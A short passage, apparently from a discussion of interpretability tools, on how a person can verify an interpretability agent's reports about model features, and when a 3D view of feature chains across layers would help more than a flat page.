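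A person could check most of the agent's reports on a flat page. For example, to check that a school feature makes the model agree with teachers, they need the texts that activate the feature and the model's replies with and without it. A 3D view would be more useful when a report describes a long chain of features across many layers and the person has to see whether the agent missed another path.
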